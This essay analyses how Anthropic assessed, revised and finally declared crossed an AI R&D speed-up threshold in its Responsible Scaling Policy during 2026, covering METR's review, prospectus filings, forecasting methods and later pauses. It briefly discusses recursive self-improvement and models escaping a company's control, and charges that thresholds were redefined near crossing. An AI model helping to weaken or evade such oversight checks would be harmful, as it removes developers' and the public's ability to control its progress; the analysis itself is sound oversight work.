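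False alarms are easier to identify in AI research than in famine relief. The IPC Famine Review Committee argues that a projection should count as effective, not inaccurate, if it prompts action that prevents the harm. This is right, but it makes a successful warning hard to distinguish from a mistaken one. Responses such as logging and better security do not slow AI research much, so later evidence can still show whether a developer had crossed the threshold. A certifier can therefore build a public record of how often its estimates were right, though this will take years because there are only a few leading developers. If it gives several developers a 40 percent chance of having crossed and about four in ten turn out to have done so, the rest are not evidence that it exaggerates.

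## How Anthropic's 2026 determinations turned on the standard applied

Anthropic judged the same speed-up threshold several times between April and November 2026, and its answers changed more than the evidence did. A different part of the definition decided each result. In April it was the cause of the acceleration, in August its size, and in November its timing.

### April: who gets the credit

In April Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, whose benchmark scores rose faster than the company's earlier trend. Anthropic credited the gains to human research, so it did not treat them as crossing the threshold. A doubling in the pace of progress counts only if automation is plausibly a substantial cause, so a company that attributes faster progress to its staff doesn't have to decide whether the pace has doubled.

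Later evidence mostly supports this decision. METR thought in November that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in the late 2025 speed-up. Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that it was fairly confident the same was true of the 2025 speed-up, though it believed its models had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace, as Zinner reports. A model can also beat the trend once because it is larger, and its successors then return to the old slope.

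But the best explanation for a gain may not be the only plausible one. If Anthropic had put the chance that AI was a substantial cause at 30 percent, human research would still have been the more likely explanation, but a plausible role for AI would be enough for a crossing under the wording the company adopted in July. To avoid a crossing on these grounds, a developer should have to show that a substantial role for AI is implausible, which is much harder than showing that people probably did most of the work.

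Credit also gets harder to divide as people and models work together. If a researcher has an idea and a model runs forty experiments that show it works, the gain would have come later if either had been missing.

### Two revisions before the July cut-off

Anthropic changed the definition of the threshold twice during these months. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, doubled productivity could count as a crossing.

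The company closed that gap in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, it also excluded AI that only makes up for a slowdown.

| Case | Version 3.0, read loosely | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles researchers' productivity and overall progress becomes 1.5 times as fast | Could count | Does not count | Does not count |
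| AI keeps progress at its old pace when it would otherwise have halved | Could count | Could count | Does not count |
| AI doubles the overall pace | Counts | Counts | Counts |

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August risk report covered Anthropic's models up to 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. It also wrote that an overall speedup above 2 seemed "plausible".

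Using the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. It concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR was right about this. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5 percent, or about a tenth of a standard deviation if the estimate was as uncertain as METR's own later one. Anthropic described its central estimate correctly but did not say that it could not tell which side of the threshold it was on, which was what mattered most to anyone watching.

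Figures that Anthropic published in the autumn could easily have added to the misunderstanding. In late September, it put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) for Claude Opus 5.5. It then gave about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model, and METR arrived at about 1.9 in November, as Mowshowitz recounts. These figures rose steadily towards 2, although Anthropic's private estimate had been just below 2 since the summer. They rest on different measures and different sets of models, so the rise is weak evidence about the pace itself.

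In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer and that companies had to slow down. The threshold officially remained uncrossed for about two more months.

Anthropic deserves credit for letting an outsider read the private version and contradict the public one. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August document, Mowshowitz admits to having been wrong to be sceptical of these reports at first, because Anthropic disclosed a lot that it did not have to, some of it rather alarming. But METR's correction appeared on 5 November, more than two months after Anthropic had told readers "not yet".

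### The July evidence under four standards

METR concluded that it was plausible that the July models had crossed what it called Anthropic's "early warning threshold". According to Zinner, though, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. These views are compatible because an event with a 40 percent chance is both plausible and unlikely.

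Anthropic's private wording implies the same lean. If the estimate *e* is below 2 and the true factor is more likely to be below *e* than above it, then

chance(factor > 2) ≤ chance(factor > *e*) < 50 percent

whatever the shape of the uncertainty. An actual number requires more assumptions. With the bell curve used earlier for METR's October estimate, now centred on 1.97, the chance of exceeding 2 is about 0.46. Moving the centre down to 1.85, to allow for Anthropic's belief that the estimate was too high, gives about 0.31. Both figures concern only the size of the speed-up, and the requirement that automation be a substantial cause would lower them somewhat.

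The table applies four standards to this evidence. Neither METR nor Anthropic gave percentages for "plausible" or "ruled out", so those in the table are one reasonable reading of the terms.

| Standard | Chance of a crossing | Measured factor required | Result for July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | At least 20% | 1.75 or more | Crossed |
| More likely than not | Above 50% | Above 2 | Not crossed |
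| Clear and convincing | At least 75% | 2.23 or more | Not crossed |
| Confidently ruled out | At most 5% | 1.54 or less | Not ruled out |

The last row counts as a crossing only if the default is cautious. Anthropic's 2025 policy had such a default, so the July evidence would probably have triggered AI R&D-5, its level for dramatic acceleration, and the demanding security requirements that came with it. Under the 2026 policy, the same measurement triggered no requirements.

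METR's phrase "early warning" supports the lowest of the four standards, since a warning issued only once a crossing is likely is hardly early. A reasonable reply is that Anthropic had already built the early warning into the threshold, because a doubled pace is some way short of the runaway process the company fears. Combining a low threshold with a low standard of proof would then count the same caution twice.

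The burden of the duties seems a better guide. At a probability of 0.46, declaring a crossing is justified if missing one would be more than about 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. At 0.31, the ratio is about 2.2, so anyone who put it higher than that should have declared a crossing in July on either figure. That would have been a reasonable view, because declaring would have added few new burdens.

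Cotra reached a firmer conclusion on 6 November, writing that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. Her conclusion rests on METR's estimate for October, so it does not contradict the researchers who leaned against a crossing in July. She also applied a different standard, accepting a best estimate of about 2 as enough, while someone who wanted 75 percent confidence could have read the same pages and answered no.

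News coverage tended to omit these distinctions. ABC News reported in the summary of *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, without giving the wide range METR had attached to its estimate.

### Three filings and a system card

Anthropic was preparing to go public that autumn, so it had to describe its risks in a prospectus filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It amended the prospectus twice within fifteen days of the first filing, and published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 in between. Zinner compared the documents.

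| Date | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, but had not designated any current model as exceeding it |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | It did not consider that this model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
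| 10 November | Second amendment | It had determined that the threshold was met, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

In the first amendment, Anthropic also admitted that it had failed to identify such an acceleration until after it had happened. It kept that admission in the second amendment but dropped the sentence about current models.

The card and the second amendment, issued within a day of each other, do not conflict, because the card concerns Anthropic's newest model and the amendment concerns what the company expected next. Suppose the acceleration factor was 1.9 in November and Anthropic expected it to reach 2.3 with the models it would train next. The company could then truthfully write that its newest model had not met the threshold and that it expected a doubling, which the policy treats as meeting it. The August statements are also consistent with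 this, since a central estimate just under 2 is "less than 2" but leaves a real chance that the factor is above 2. The card records that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers, so the replacement clause played no part.

The change between 2 and 10 November is harder to explain. According to DoNews' *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (2026), Anthropic based the earlier statement on internal estimates and expectations of future models, largely the same basis it gave eight days later. If the policy counts an expected doubling as a crossing, a company that expects one has already crossed the threshold and is not merely approaching it. The most natural reading is that Anthropic grew more confident, considering a doubling possible on 2 November and probable by 10 November. METR's assessment, published on 5 November, might have prompted Anthropic to reconsider, although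 the company had held the underlying data all along.

If "may imminently meet" implies that the threshold had not yet been met, Cotra and Anthropic disagreed in the first week of November about whether it had been. They could have disagreed even if they accepted all the same numbers, because Cotra treated a best estimate of about 2 as sufficient and Anthropic evidently wanted more than that.

The wording also matters for the full external review that Anthropic's policy can require for a "highly capable" model. Anthropic based its declaration on future models and cleared Mythos 5.2, so it announced a crossing without applying that label to its newest released model.

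A prospectus is an odd place for such an announcement. Companies have good reason to disclose a risk to investors on fairly weak evidence, because investors may sue if the company conceals it. Under a safety policy, a declaration brings duties, so companies have reason to avoid making one. In a prospectus, a statement that AI is speeding up the company's research may also attract buyers. DoNews noted that the disclosure both supported Anthropic's claim to a technical advantage and warned of new limits on its business. Two days after the declaration, Zinner could find no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

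### Declaring on a forecast

The case for relying on a forecast is that a rule accepting only observed doublings will almost certainly be late. If a certifier measures the pace over the previous twelve months and the true pace doubles on 1 January, the measured factor is only 1.5 by 1 July, because half of the period still reflects the old pace. It reaches 2 at the end of December, after the developer has made two years' worth of progress at the old pace. A shorter period would show the change sooner, but it would include fewer models, so the estimate would be much noisier.

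Outsiders can in principle check a measurement, but not an expectation that a company keeps to itself. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR saw forecasts for a future model, but Anthropic had it redact them, along with other material.

The word "expect" also needs a time limit. Without one, anyone who believes AI will eventually automate research already expects a doubling, and Anthropic could have declared a crossing as soon as it wrote the clause.

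A forecast that others could test would name a quantity, a date and a probability. For instance, Anthropic might say there is a 70 percent chance that its capability index will rise at least twice as fast as the baseline over 2027. The forecast would also have to cover the cause, because a doubling that came mainly from new data centres would not count.

One way to test the forecast would be to apply its method to the data Anthropic had in July 2026 and check whether it predicts the scores Anthropic's models achieved by October. An evaluator with METR's access could run this test in confidence and publish only the result. Early scores from a partly trained model would also be useful evidence, as would measured gains in algorithmic efficiency, which normally appear before the models that benefit from them.

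A company can keep a forecast secret from rivals and still prove later that it hasn't changed the text. It first publishes a cryptographic hash of the forecast, a short string computed from the text. The hash reveals nothing useful about the text, and practically no other text will match it. When the date arrives, the company releases the forecast, and anyone can check it against the hash.

Refuting a forecast takes longer because one failure proves very little. A forecaster who gives 70 percent should be wrong three times in ten. If Anthropic made ten separate forecasts at 70 percent and those probabilities were sound, the chance of three or fewer coming true would be about 1 percent, assuming the outcomes were independent. Short-range predictions about individual benchmarks would build up such a record in months, while a single prediction about the yearly pace might take years to provide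 any evidence.

A company can also make its own forecast wrong by acting on it. Suppose Anthropic expected a factor of 2.2 for the coming year and then stopped work for six weeks as a precaution. If progress halted during the pause, the factor would fall to 2.2 × 46/52, or about 1.95, and the forecast would look wrong. The forecast should therefore state the pace the company expects if it does not deliberately slow down.

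Recent forecasts in this field have been poor, mostly because people underestimated progress. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, as Mowshowitz points out. These underestimates, along with Anthropic's admission that it had missed an earlier acceleration, make the company's forecast of a doubling easier to believe. The forecast could still be too high, since people who have just been surprised by fast progress can easily overcorrect.

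### After 10 November

It is hard to identify anything Anthropic did because of the declaration. In the filing, the company wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and that more reports would follow. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy just before its shares began trading, but does not specify which measures this involved.

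Much larger steps came on 30 November. According to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model from November to January and would wait longer if its security was still unsatisfactory by then. It had also paused general releases and postponed the full internal use of a frontier model. It moved staff to security and monitoring, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to judge without knowing how serious the issues were.

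These steps go beyond Anthropic's written plans for the threshold, which do not include delaying training. But Reuters did not connect the steps to the declaration, and Amodei described the training delay as a proactive choice not prompted by any incident. The company might have taken the same steps without the declaration. If so, the formal threshold influenced its conduct less than its leaders' general unease about the pace, which Amodei had been expressing since September.

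Amodei proposed that the law bar developers from using a new frontier model to improve its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Anthropic's critics thought this was too little. Häggström calculated that if six more generations of models would take AI beyond the company's control, six such waits would delay that by 84 days. This is an upper limit, because he assumed that all progress would stop during each wait. Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment and a small first step that Anthropic may lengthen.

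The physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling prospective investors that self-improvement was the company's competitive advantage. Techkoll attributes the claim about investors to Tegmark alone. The published filings contain milder versions of both messages.

Public evidence since then has not settled whether the pace has doubled. METR's November update by Kinniment and colleagues covered public models, but Anthropic's determination depends on models the public has not seen.

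### Whether the threshold moved

Critics of Anthropic's policy say the company moves its thresholds when its models get close to them, and the timing of its revisions gives this charge some support. In March 2025, Anthropic split its existing research threshold into two levels, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatic acceleration. In February 2026, when tests could no longer easily rule out the lower level, it replaced both and dropped the rule about acting as though a threshold had been crossed. The April and July revisions each removed an interpretation under which the threshold would have been easier to cross.

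The July revision might well have decided the outcome. METR's factor of 1.97 compares Anthropic's pace with its past pace. The reading that the company excluded in July would instead compare Anthropic's pace with what it would have been without AI. If the pace without AI were just 2 percent below the past pace, the factor would be 1.97/0.98, or about 2.01. The new wording took effect one week before the cut-off date for the August risk report.

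There is no evidence that Anthropic changed the wording for that reason, and both revisions fit its stated aim of capturing the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement. People who write a definition years before it applies usually find gaps in it as real cases approach, so we should expect honest companies, as well as evasive ones, to revise their definitions near the threshold.

Karnofsky adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He concedes that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself irrevocably. His defense addresses the accusation of a broken promise better than the worry about thresholds, because outsiders can't rely on a threshold that a developer can redefine at any time, even if the developer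 warned them in advance that it could.

The November declaration is the best evidence against the charge. Anthropic could have delayed it for months by waiting for an observed doubling and citing the uncertainty in METR's estimate. Instead, it relied on the part of the clause that brought the crossing forward. A more suspicious reading is that declaring had few consequences by then, because nine months earlier the company had removed the requirements most likely to force a pause. GovAI described that change as the policy's most significant update yet. Both readings fit what happened, and only a threshold that imposed burdensome duties would show which is right.

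Anthropic may revise its policy again. DoNews reports that in early November the company was considering an update to preserve human control over the development of its models. Anthropic also said it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. If it does change the policy, it could reduce the suspicion this time by assessing the first models after the change under both the old and new wording and publishing both results.
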